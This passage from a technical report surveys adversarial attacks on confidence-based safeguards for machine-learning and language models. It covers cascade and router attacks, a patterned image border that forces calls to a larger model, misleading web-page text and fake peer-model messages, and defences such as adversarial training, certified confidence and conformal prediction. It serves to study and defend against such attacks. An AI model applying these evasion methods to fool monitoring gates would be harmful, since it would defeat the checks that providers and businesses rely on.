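Sun and colleagues also tried filters that cut suspicious text off the end of a query. With the gold headlines, three such filters raised accuracy under attack from 23% to between 41.5% and 50%. Stricter settings caught more attacks but also flagged more clean headlines. The most effective filter caught 79% of the attacks and flagged 45.5% of the clean headlines. The added text was mostly a conspicuous jumble of words, and the attack was not designed to evade the filters, so these results are probably close to the best case for the filters.

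### Calling the stronger model every time

Liu and colleagues studied an attacker with the opposite aim, a user who wants the large model to answer every question while the provider pays for it. Their cascades answer questions about images, and the gate compares the small model's confidence with a threshold. The attacker does not know the threshold or which of the first three scores described above the gate uses, but needs the logits of the small model or a closely related one.

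The attack shrinks the image slightly and puts a patterned border around it. The same border works on new images and questions, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. The attacker optimizes the border to spread the small model's probabilities more evenly over the possible next tokens. This lowers all three scores at once, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the gate.

Liu and colleagues set how even the probabilities should be by dividing the model's clean logits by a temperature of 3 or 4. Developers use the same operation to correct overconfidence. With logits of 3, 2 and 1, a temperature of 3 lowers the largest probability from 0.67 to 0.45 without changing the order of the options. The effect is much stronger with a language model's large vocabulary. If one token's logit is 15 higher than those of 100,000 others, a temperature of 3 lowers its probability from 0.97 to less than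 0.002.

The table shows the average scores on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, for the small models Gemma4-E2B and Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Score | Gemma, clean | Gemma, attacked | Qwen, clean | Qwen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

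Gemma's answer probability fell furthest, to an average of 0.04. Because the model outputs its most likely token, this means that usually no token had a substantial probability. The agreement score cannot go below 0.2, and Qwen's came close to that, so the fall in agreement is larger than it looks.

In most settings, the border made the cascade send nearly every query to the large model, even when the threshold would normally have sent only a small share. The large model could still answer because the border left the picture readable. With a threshold meant to send 10% of clean queries onward, accuracy on MMMU rose from 40.2% to 55.1% for the Gemma cascade and from 42.0% to 59.7% for the Qwen cascade. The attacker gets better answers, and the provider loses the savings the cascade was built for.

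Ordinary blur hardly changed how often the gate called the large model. The gate may have failed to detect the damage, or the blur may have done too little harm to matter. Of three simple defences, JPEG compression weakened the attack most, followed by added noise, while reducing the number of colours had little effect. None restored the gate's normal behaviour. A border made for one collection of questions worked almost as well on two others.

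### One gate, two attackers

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the same gate sent 21% of the gold headlines to the large model under one attack and 84.5% under another. Liu and colleagues lowered scores taken from the answering model's own probabilities, while Khanmohammadi and colleagues had raised such scores for wrong answers on other vision-language models. No experiment here both raises and lowers one such score on the same model, but the two results together give little reason to think that only one direction is possible.

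As with object detectors, moving the threshold hinders one attacker and helps the other. A provider whose bills are rising because of forced calls has a reason to lower the threshold, which would make it easier for an attacker to keep inputs from reaching the large model.

A gate that calls the large model too rarely is the more serious failure, because it returns wrong answers with no warning. Calling the model too often wastes money but may improve the answers, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests. The difference in seriousness is smaller when the next stage is a person, such as the clerk, because an attacker could flood them with doubtful invoices.

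### Choosing a model before there is an answer

Some systems use a router, which picks a model based on the query before any model has answered. Providers can train the router to estimate how difficult a query is, so that easy queries go to a cheap model. Liu and colleagues review earlier attacks in which altered queries changed the router's choice without reducing the quality of the answer.

Sun and colleagues regard attacks on routers as a simpler case of their own attack on cascades, because the attacker has to fool only one component. An attack on a cascade has to fool both the small model and the gate to produce a wrong answer, and a change that fools one can undo the effect of a change that fools the other. A router has no answer to check, so it has to rely on the query, and the attacker may have written all of it.

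## Training models to lose confidence under attack

Developers can train a model to be less confident under attack, which is the best argument for using confidence as a warning signal. Ordinary training includes no attacked images, so it never penalises the model for being confident on them. Adversarial training does include them, and it lowers confidence in wrong answers as a side effect. Some later methods explicitly train for low confidence under attack.

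### A side effect of adversarial training

In the usual form of adversarial training, from Mądry and colleagues, the developer searches around each training image for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed image. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, showed why this limits confident errors. If a wrong class has a probability of at least p, the right class has at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least −log(1 − p). Let L be the highest loss that a permitted change can cause, averaged over all images. Then the share of images on which an attacker can produce a wrong answer with a confidence of at least p is no more than

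L / (−log(1 − p)),

because a larger share would push the average above L. With L = 0.5, the limit is 72% of images for a confidence of 0.5, 22% for 0.9 and 11% for 0.99. Confidence can therefore be informative even if training only partly succeeds. For an ordinary network, L is usually so large that the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

Wu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained to resist changes of up to about 0.03 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and searched for the most confident error they could cause on each.

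| Change per pixel | Gate threshold | Images with an error, no gate | Images with an accepted error | Correct clean images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

When the changes to an image are small, a confidence threshold works on a network trained this way. An ordinary network with a threshold of 0.99 accepted errors on 98.9% of the images even at the smallest budget. Grabinski and colleagues later compared 71 robust networks with ordinary ones and confirmed the advantage under PGD. But at 0.030, the budget used in training, a threshold of 0.90 rejects few of the errors. A threshold of 0.99 rejects about half of them, but also almost a quarter of the clean images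 that the network classified correctly.

The same paper shows how much such figures depend on the attack. With a different attack at the 0.030 budget, Wu and colleagues found errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 on only 26 of 300 images, and estimated with 90% statistical confidence that such errors existed for at most 19% of images. Their PGD attack found such errors for 29.7% of images, so the count of 26 could not support an upper limit.

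They suspected that 0.03 was too large a range in which to require correct, confident answers. They suggested requiring them only within a smaller range, such as 0.01, and training the network to be unsure beyond it.

### Making low confidence the target

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) introduced CCAT, a method that trains a network to become less confident as the adversarial change to an input grows. Standard adversarial training trains the network to give the right answer for all changes up to a size limit, ε, but doesn't train it on larger ones, so attacks that slightly exceed ε often succeed. CCAT is meant to keep the network's confidence low beyond ε as well.

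For a change of size ‖δ‖ to an image with K possible classes, the target probabilities are

λ · (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) · 1/K,

where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

At λ = 1 the target is complete certainty in the right class, and at λ = 0 every class gets the same probability. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target confidence fall very quickly. With ten classes, the targets are:

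| Change as a share of ε | Right class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels. For the other half, an attack searches for the change to each image that makes the model most confident in a wrong class, so training targets the errors that would pass a confidence threshold. The developer then sets that threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images.

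CCAT also avoids much of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes. Without a gate, it misclassified 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for standard adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images.

### Attacks not used in training

Stutz and colleagues trained their networks against only one kind of attack, which changes each pixel by up to 0.03, then tested them against others. They used seven attack methods with many restarts and kept the most confident result for each image. The table shows the error rate among images for which at least one permitted version passed the gate. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

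| Attack | SVHN, standard adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 per pixel (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Up to 0.06 per pixel | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limited overall size (L2) | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Limited sum of changes (L1) | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
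| Limited number of pixels (L0) | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

This is strong evidence that low confidence can carry over to attacks the network wasn't trained on, but the benefit is uneven. On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse than standard adversarial training against the attack used in training, and almost as badly as standard adversarial training when that attack's budget was doubled.

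CCAT was also unusually hard to attack, which makes its results less trustworthy. On SVHN, the best single attack run gave an error rate of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs gave 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the corresponding error rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. If different runs keep finding different errors, a better attack may find more.

Later attacks were more effective against confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT). In tests by Pang and colleagues, CCAT's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images was 51.7% under PGD but 34.2% under an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. The accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) also designed stronger attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. Even with no penalty for rejecting altered images, CCAT failed on 72.3% of CIFAR-10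 images, while standard adversarial training with a simple confidence threshold failed on 50.0%.

### The cost of rejecting tiny changes

In most tests of robust rejection, a gate succeeds whenever it stops an altered image. Chen and colleagues objected that the network could often have classified the image correctly, and that stopping it has drawbacks. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign may need a person to take over.

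On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images. Its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, meaning that for this share of images, it classified the clean version correctly and no attack got a wrong answer accepted. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, the attacks found a change of 0.02 or less (about five brightness levels out of 255) that made CCAT reject the image.

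CCAT's training target explains much of this. Stutz and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST. At a change of 0.02, one fifteenth of that budget, λ has already fallen to 0.50 and the target confidence is only 0.55. Random noise of the same size need not have this effect, but an attacker could exploit it to flood a clerk with invoices.

Chen and colleagues' stratified measure accounts for this drawback. An accepted error always carries a penalty of 1. In one version, a rejection also carries a penalty of 1 if the change is no larger than a chosen fraction of the budget, and none if it is larger. The attacker chooses whichever outcome has the higher penalty. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a fraction of 5%, CCAT's average penalty rose from 0.723 to the maximum of 1.000, while that of standard adversarial training with a threshold rose only from 0.500 to 0.501. The largest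 change for which rejection is penalized here is only 0.4 of a brightness level, too small to be preserved in an ordinary image file, but the MNIST changes are large enough to be preserved.

Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), an alternative to using the confidence score, runs a short PGD attack on each image and rejects the image if a tiny change can alter the answer. The system therefore gives no answer for images in a band around the decision boundary. Suppose every clean image is at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and the band extends 0.25ε on each side. A change of less than 0.5ε cannot move an image into the band, so the system still gives the right answer. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker needs a change of at least ε to move the image across the boundary and out the far side of the band.

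Real images are often closer to the decision boundary. The best version of CPR, built on a TRADES network, had a loss of 0.429 on CIFAR-10, and penalizing the rejection of slightly perturbed images did not raise it. When the attack budget doubled, the loss rose to 0.781. CPR did better than the confidence thresholds it was compared with, but an attacker can still defeat it on many images. It also adds ten rounds of gradient calculation to every prediction.

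### How good a score could be

Pang and colleagues also used the probability of the true class as an ideal score on an adversarially trained network, to see how much a better score could add to adversarial training. As before, the thresholds keep at least 95% of correctly classified images.

| CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy with no gate | With a confidence gate | With the ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
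| Clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Ten steps of PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

The confidence gate adds less than 4 points under attack, while the ideal score adds 35. Even the ideal score makes mistakes, because an adversarially trained network often spreads its probability across classes. It may classify one image correctly while giving the true class only 0.35, and misclassify another while giving the true class 0.40 and a wrong class 0.45.

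Such overlaps disappear if the system first rejects every answer with a confidence of 0.5 or less. Among the remaining answers, the true class has a probability above 0.5 if the answer is right and below 0.5 if it is wrong. Confidence and the ideal score together can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

Pang and colleagues trained a small additional network to approximate the ideal score when the true class is unknown. The network outputs a correction factor A between 0 and 1, and the learned score is the confidence multiplied by A. The best value of A is the true class's probability divided by the top probability, which is 1 for a right answer and less for a wrong one.

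Their theorem shows that if A is within ξ/2 of its best value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the learned score is above 0.5 for every right answer and below 0.5 for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.2, A may be off by at most 0.1 and the confidence must exceed 0.56. A right answer with a confidence of 0.6 then has a learned score of at least 0.54. A wrong answer with the same confidence leaves a probability of at most 0.4 for the true class, so its learned score is at most 0.46.

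The assumption about A has to hold on the attacked image, and nobody can check this without knowing the true class. If an attacker finds an image on which A is too high, the theorem no longer applies. Pang and colleagues compare learning A to within ξ = 0.1 with training a 20-class classifier, and they expect A to be that accurate on about 70 to 90% of ordinary test images. Making A reliably accurate under every permitted change is harder, and they compare it with training a certified classifier. In their tests, only about half of the attacked images met the theorem's conditions.

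The learned score closed very little of the gap. Under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy among accepted images was 58.21% with the learned score and 57.30% with ordinary confidence. The learned score kept a small advantage when attacks targeted both it and the classifier. The ideal score shows that a perfect rejector would be valuable, but most of its advantage comes from using the correct label.

### Certified confidence

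Randomized smoothing can give guarantees for both familiar and unfamiliar images, while certified OOD detection covers only unfamiliar ones. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's class probabilities over them. A small change to the image barely changes the overall set of noisy copies, so the average cannot change much.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far it can fall. If a class has an average probability of p, then after any change of overall size R it still has at least

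Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, R is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, an average of 0.90 cannot fall below about 0.61 for any change of size 0.25 or less.

This guarantees that if a received image has an average confidence of at least 0.85, every image within a distance of 0.25 has an average above 0.5 for the same class. That includes the original image, if an attacker changed it by no more than that distance. A gate that requires an average of at least 0.85 therefore never accepts an answer that such an attack has changed, apart from a small chance of error in estimating the average.

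Kumar and colleagues tightened the limit by using the whole spread of scores. For instance, if every noisy copy scores exactly 0.55, no finite change to the image can alter the average, although the simpler formula would allow a large fall. Their experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image.

The certificate covers only small changes. A change of size 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is about one brightness level per colour value. The usual attack budget of eight levels has a size of about 1.74, where the formula's lower limit is practically zero. The certificate also guarantees stability, not accuracy, so the gate will accept an error if the network already misreads a clean image with high confidence. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method does not ensure good calibration.

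*CalCErt* (2026) begins to address calibration by proving upper limits on the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin. It reports usable limits across 220 combinations of medical imaging task, network and type of image change. A doctor still cannot tell from these limits whether a particular scan is safe to accept. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, argues more broadly that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

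### Robust rejection in 2025 and 2026

CCAT, the paired scores and certified confidence are several years old, but newer training methods have not solved the problem. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared adversarial training methods under the same conditions and found that higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with better rejection. On CIFAR-10, three strong earlier methods could accept between 18% and 26% of attacked images with an error rate of 5%.

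Even these figures may be too favourable. The benchmark used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed to change the label. When it fails, it returns the original image, so right answers can keep their normal confidence and are easier to separate from wrong ones. With Pang and colleagues' learned score, accuracy among accepted images was 84.32% under AutoAttack but only 58.21% under PGD. An attack that maximised the confidence of each error would probably leave fewer images that a gate could safely accept.

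Sournac and colleagues also propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and the system converts these amounts to probabilities by adding 1 to each and dividing by the new total. With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give that class a probability of 0.91, while 9 units give it only 0.53. During training, the method finds the input change that most distorts the evidence and teaches the network to keep the evidence stable under that change.

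Averaged over clean and attacked images, EV-AT reached 71.84% accuracy, compared with 70.29% for the best earlier method. The share of images that were both wrong and accepted, averaged over all levels of coverage, fell from 7.68% to 6.52%. The improvement is consistent but modest, and the reported attacks were not designed specifically to create strong evidence for a wrong class.

Results for larger models are less encouraging. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to make their confidence probes for vision-language models resist attack by penalising a probe whenever a change to the image moved its score but not the model's answer. None of the twelve combinations of model and question set produced a probe that was both informative and robust. They trained eleven of the probes against a weaker attack than the one used for testing, which may understate what training can do. But the remaining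 probe, trained against the full-strength attack for LLaVA, reached an AUROC of only 0.517 under attack in its most robust version. It is still unknown whether more computing power could produce a better probe.

Without such training, a model can remain highly confident even when an attack severely reduces its accuracy. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that inserting misleading text into web pages cut the accuracy of a model called Jev 1.13 from 94.79% to 36.81%, while its average confidence was still 83.37%. Raising the confidence threshold rejected more answers but did not reliably remove the errors.

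## What any warning signal can and cannot guarantee

Confidence scores, disagreement between predictions, scores for unfamiliar input and special training all leave gaps that an attacker can use. A better signal might still exist, but a theorem about detectors in general limits how much we can expect from it. Even a signal that caught 95% of attacks would be hard to use as a fail-safe trigger, because attacks are rare and attackers can try again.

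### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that withstands changes up to size ε can build a classifier that withstands changes up to size ε/2. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It withstands attacks on an image if it labels the clean image correctly, rather than rejecting it, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

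The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector and, if the detector accepts the input, returns its label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

Suppose ε is eight brightness levels per pixel, and an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by up to four. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, the label must be "cat", because the photograph is within eight levels of the original. If the detector rejects it, the search covers every image within four levels of the altered photograph. That includes the original, so the search always finds an image the detector accepts. It may not find the original itself, but any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the label is still "cat". Similarly,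 an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of size ε. The detector rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Chen and colleagues tested a consistency check that approximates this with a short search. A misclassified altered image would get past the ideal detector only if every point within ε/2 of it got the same wrong label. But the classifier is known to be right at one of those points, halfway back to the original, so the detector rejects the image. It also rejects clean images close to a decision boundary. If computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject therefore roughly doubles the size of change that a system can withstand.

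### What strong detection claims imply

Researchers would doubt a claim that a classifier gets 90% of CIFAR-10 images right under changes of four levels, because the best result Tramèr knew of was about 79%. A detector with 90% at eight levels would imply that such a classifier exists, although the claim about the detector sounds more plausible.

Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one known, usually by a wide margin. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at an attack size where the best classifier reached 30%. The results for Feinman and colleagues' dropout-based detector, which Carlini and Wagner had already defeated, implied at least 43% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best classifier.

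These figures come from adding up a detector's false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors. One detector for CIFAR-10 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves at least 56% of images safe. The best classifier kept 10% safe against attacks half that size. On handwritten digits, the same detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks designed to evade it. But those attacks could change a digit by more than the average distance between it and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace one genuine digit with another, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

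The theorem doesn't prove that any of these detectors fail. Their developers had either unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or tested against weak attacks, and most had used only fixed attacks. Results backed by mathematical proofs of robustness agree closely with the theorem. A certified classifier reached 39% at four levels, and a certified detector reached 37% at eight.

The theorem has three limits. First, for a deep network, the search in step 2 could take an impractical amount of computing, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing does, but that is a judgement from experience. Second, the theorem doesn't apply to adversarial patches, such as stickers. Its proof needs a measure of distance that obeys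 the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for patches, the number of neighbouring pixels covered, does not. Third, the theorem does little to rule out useful detectors with many false alarms, because it counts false alarms as failures. A company willing to have clerks check half of its invoices could still use a detector that flags half of all clean inputs.

### What a coverage guarantee assumes

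Conformal prediction seems to offer what the other signals lack, a guarantee that holds for any model. It returns a set of possible answers, and the developer chooses how often the set must contain the right one. The usual version scores each label y by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the model's probability for that label, and keeps every label with a score of at most q. To find q, the developer calculates the scores of the correct labels on n calibration examples and takes the k-th smallest, where

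k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of misses the developer will tolerate.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If a new input comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This relies on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new input would not change any probabilities.

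The 90% guarantee applies to all inputs together, so it may not hold for the ones a gate accepts. A gate could, for example, accept an answer when the set contains only one label and send everything else to a clerk. If half of the inputs get a single label and all the misses are among them, 20% of the accepted answers are wrong, even without an attacker.

The ranking argument fails when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose that, after calibration, the text gate keeps any reading of a digit that has a probability of at least 0.30. A smudged 1 gets 0.50 for "1" and 0.45 for "7", so the gate keeps both and the clerk sees the invoice. An attacker then alters the image until "1" gets 0.28 and "7" gets 0.67, so the gate keeps only "7" and accepts it.

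*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) measured this on photographs, with a coverage target of 90%. The table compares ordinary prediction sets with sets built to withstand the attack.

| Images | Possible labels | Ordinary coverage | Ordinary set size | Robust coverage | Robust set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.8% | 1.7 | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 89.0% | 6.7 | 97.1% | 22.5 |
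| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.6% | 38.2 | 95.8% | 72.5 |

Ordinary coverage fell only slightly because the attacks were tiny. On CIFAR-10 their overall size was at most 0.03, while the usual budget of eight levels per pixel allows changes almost 60 times as large. In a simulation where the model predicted a range for a numerical reward, a stronger attack reduced coverage to 74.5%. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui et al., 2024) reports that under attacks of the usual size, conformal methods don't give informative sets unless the model has had adversarial training.

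With language models, an attacker may not need to change the question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models on questions each model answered alone, then showed them messages, supposedly from other models, that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell well below its target, and much further on questions where the model had been unsure. Standard corrections for a change in the inputs did not help, because the questions were the same.

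### What robust versions restore

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to inputs that an attacker has changed by a limited amount. Methods of this kind keep every label that might have been in the set before the change. In the digit example, suppose the permitted change can move a probability by at most 0.25. The gate then keeps every reading with a probability of at least 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The attacked image still has 0.28 for "1", so the clerk sees it. But the clerk now also sees clean digits whose top two readings have probabilities of 0.93 and 0.06.

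The hard part is proving how far a score can move. Gendler and colleagues averaged scores over many noisy copies of the input, as in the certified confidence scores described earlier. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) found that their proof left out the error from using a finite number of copies. With that error included, the method returned every possible label on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which guarantees that the correct label is included but gives no useful information. Further improvements cut the average set to 2.3, 18.3 and 59 labels respectively.

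*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids the noisy copies by using networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. On ImageNet, its prediction sets averaged 111 of 1,000 labels, while those of a competing noise-based method contained all 1,000. The earlier paper had reported 59 labels while permitting a change more than ten times as large, so the competing method's settings may partly explain its failure. Massena and colleagues also found a mistake in Gendler and colleagues' estimate of how far ordinary coverage can fall under attack. The corrected estimate needs a second set of labelled examples but holds for attacks of every size at once.

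One noisy copy can be enough, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, showed. They add random noise once to each input and calibrate for a higher coverage c than they need. After any change of overall size up to r, coverage is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ),

the limit for certified confidence with coverage in place of probability. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a developer who wants 90% under attack has to calibrate for 96.3%. For the usual budget on a CIFAR-10 image, where r is about 1.74, the figure is about 99.9999%, which takes around a million calibration examples. The guarantee is also an average over the noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

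A developer can instead calibrate on attacked examples. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that this keeps coverage close to its target when the real attacks are about as strong as the ones used for calibration, but that stronger attacks push coverage below the target. They used only single-step attacks, so a more thorough search for adversarial inputs might lower coverage further.

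Another approach, in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), is to try to compute the score only from properties of network traffic that the attacker's changes don't affect. It is harder to guarantee something other than coverage, such as a limit on the money lost to errors. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), this requires finding the worst possible loss for every calibration example, each of which is a separate certification problem.

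A fraudster could still exploit even a perfect robust version. The guarantee assumes that the original inputs arrive at random and that the attacker only alters them. With a target of 90%, the set may omit the correct answer for up to one input in ten, and an attacker who can also choose which document to submit can look for one of those inputs.

### Rare attacks and repeated tries

Suppose a signal catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of clean inputs. Most of the signals in this report do worse against an attacker who knows about them. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. The signal catches 95 of the attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. At two minutes per alarm, it would take clerks about 1,670 hours to find those 95 attacks, assuming they recognised every one. For half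 of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one clean input in 10,500.

Gursoy and Mansard's detector would raise as many false alarms but find only about 6 to 13 of the 100 attacks.

Low precision matters less if responding to an alarm is quick and safe. A clerk can compare an invoice with a purchase order in a few minutes, but a car that braked for 527 alarms to avoid one attack would be dangerous.

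Attackers can also try more than once. If a gate stops each attempt with a probability of 95%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

To keep that chance to 5%, the gate would have to stop 99.74% of attempts. Attempts are rarely independent, though. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same file to a gate with no randomness, but one who learns from each rejection can do better than the formula predicts. The attack on cheques worked this way, using thousands of queries.

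Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If the company blocks a supplier after three alarms, the attacker gets at most three tries, and the chance of success falls to 14%. This works only if opening a new supplier account is difficult, and honest suppliers will sometimes trigger alarms too. Testing several inputs from one source together may also help. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that a statistical test reliably flagged groups of 10 to 100 inputs that included adversarial ones. But if one input in 10,000 is an attack, about 99% of random groups of 100 would contain none.

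### Accidents and careless attacks

By the same arithmetic, confidence is useful against accidental errors, because they are common. If 5% of readings are wrong, and the gate again catches 95% of the wrong readings and stops 5% of the correct ones, half of its alarms are real.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for when a human check is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that a reading is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a check and r the chance that an error remains after it. Checking is worthwhile if

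p < 1 − r − c/L.

If a check costs 3 and leaves an error rate of 2%, an invoice on which an error would cost 6,000 is worth checking unless p, the probability of no error, is at least about 0.98. If an error would cost only 30, the threshold is 0.88. A calibrated confidence score is a reasonable estimate of p when errors are accidental. For an attacked invoice, the score may be 0.99 when p is close to zero, and following the rule then means paying without a check.

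Lonkar also calculates that a company must check 2,995 independent fields and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one critical field in 1,000 is wrong. Invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, so the real number is higher. A sample of any size provides no evidence about attacks unless it includes documents that someone has attacked.

A gate also makes careless attacks harder. In the 2017 study, a classifier trained with an extra output for adversarial inputs either recognised more than 80% of them or forced the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger. Tramèr's comparison suggests that the detection results were somewhat overstated. Still, an attacker who uses a standard attack without adapting it will often fail, and larger changes are more likely to be visible or to be lost in printing and compression.

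### Checks outside the attacked component

A company can check an invoice against its own records instead of relying on the confidence of the software that reads it. Suppose the company issued a purchase order for 1,840.00 before the supplier sent an invoice that the software reads as 7,840.00. The altered image can't change the purchase order, so comparing the two amounts exposes the difference however confident the software is.

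Lonkar recommends cross-checks between invoices, purchase orders and payment records, provided that each check compares the same quantity. For instance, an invoice total should match the gross amount in a payment record, not the net amount after deductions. Lonkar gives no measurements, so we don't know how many attacked invoices these checks would stop.

The value of a second source depends on whether it can fail together with the first, as with combined scores for unfamiliar input. Cao and colleagues printed objects that neither camera nor LiDAR detected, which shows that different sensors can share a failure. Hu and Su found the same with language models. Coverage fell further for the averaged answers of four models than for three of the four alone, because all four had read the same false messages. Comparing an invoice with its purchase order is therefore a stronger check than having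 four models read the same scan. That comparison loses its value if the software fills in missing purchase orders from the invoice.

A cheaper option is for the company to set rules on permitted values, such as requiring the account number to be on a list of approved accounts and the figures on the invoice to add up. Lonkar warns that figures may fail to add up because of a mistake in the original document, and can add up by coincidence even if the software misread them. The attacks on cheques and invoices suggest that requiring a fraudster to forge several figures makes fraud harder but not impossible, so the strongest rules use at least one value from outside the document.

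The company can also limit what the payment step may do. If that step never pays more than 2% above the purchase order without a second approval, the altered invoice can cost the company at most 36.80 instead of 6,000.00. This holds even if every model in the chain is wrong with complete confidence, as long as the attacker can't change the order or the limit. Small losses can add up over many invoices, so a monthly limit per supplier is also useful. For systems in which models read each other's messages, Hu and Su similarly recommend that a prediction set with a single answer should not be enough for the system to act without a person.

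The company has to decide what happens when a check gives no result. If the software pays unless something raises an alarm, an attack that triggers no alarm succeeds. If the purchase order must confirm the amount first, the software holds the payment when that confirmation is missing. Lonkar's framework supports the second approach by recording a value as missing, illegible or ambiguous instead of filling it in, and by treating a missing confidence score as unavailable.

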